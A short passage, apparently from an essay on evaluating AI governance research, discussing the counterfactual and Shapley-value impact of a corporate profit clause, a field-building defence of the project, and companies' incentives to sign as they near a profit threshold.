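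If no company has changed its plans because of the clause, its counterfactual effect on those plans is zero. Its Shapley value would also be zero if it made no difference in any combination with other causes. In the invented example, by contrast, either paper could have brought about the law by itself, and removing one would have changed nothing only because the other was there.

Under the field-building model, the project could still have been worthwhile, because its authors may have learned things about corporate law and AI profits that they used in other work. That defence would be more convincing if researchers said in advance what they expected to learn and who would use it. A company could still sign, but it would have less reason to as it got closer to the profit threshold.
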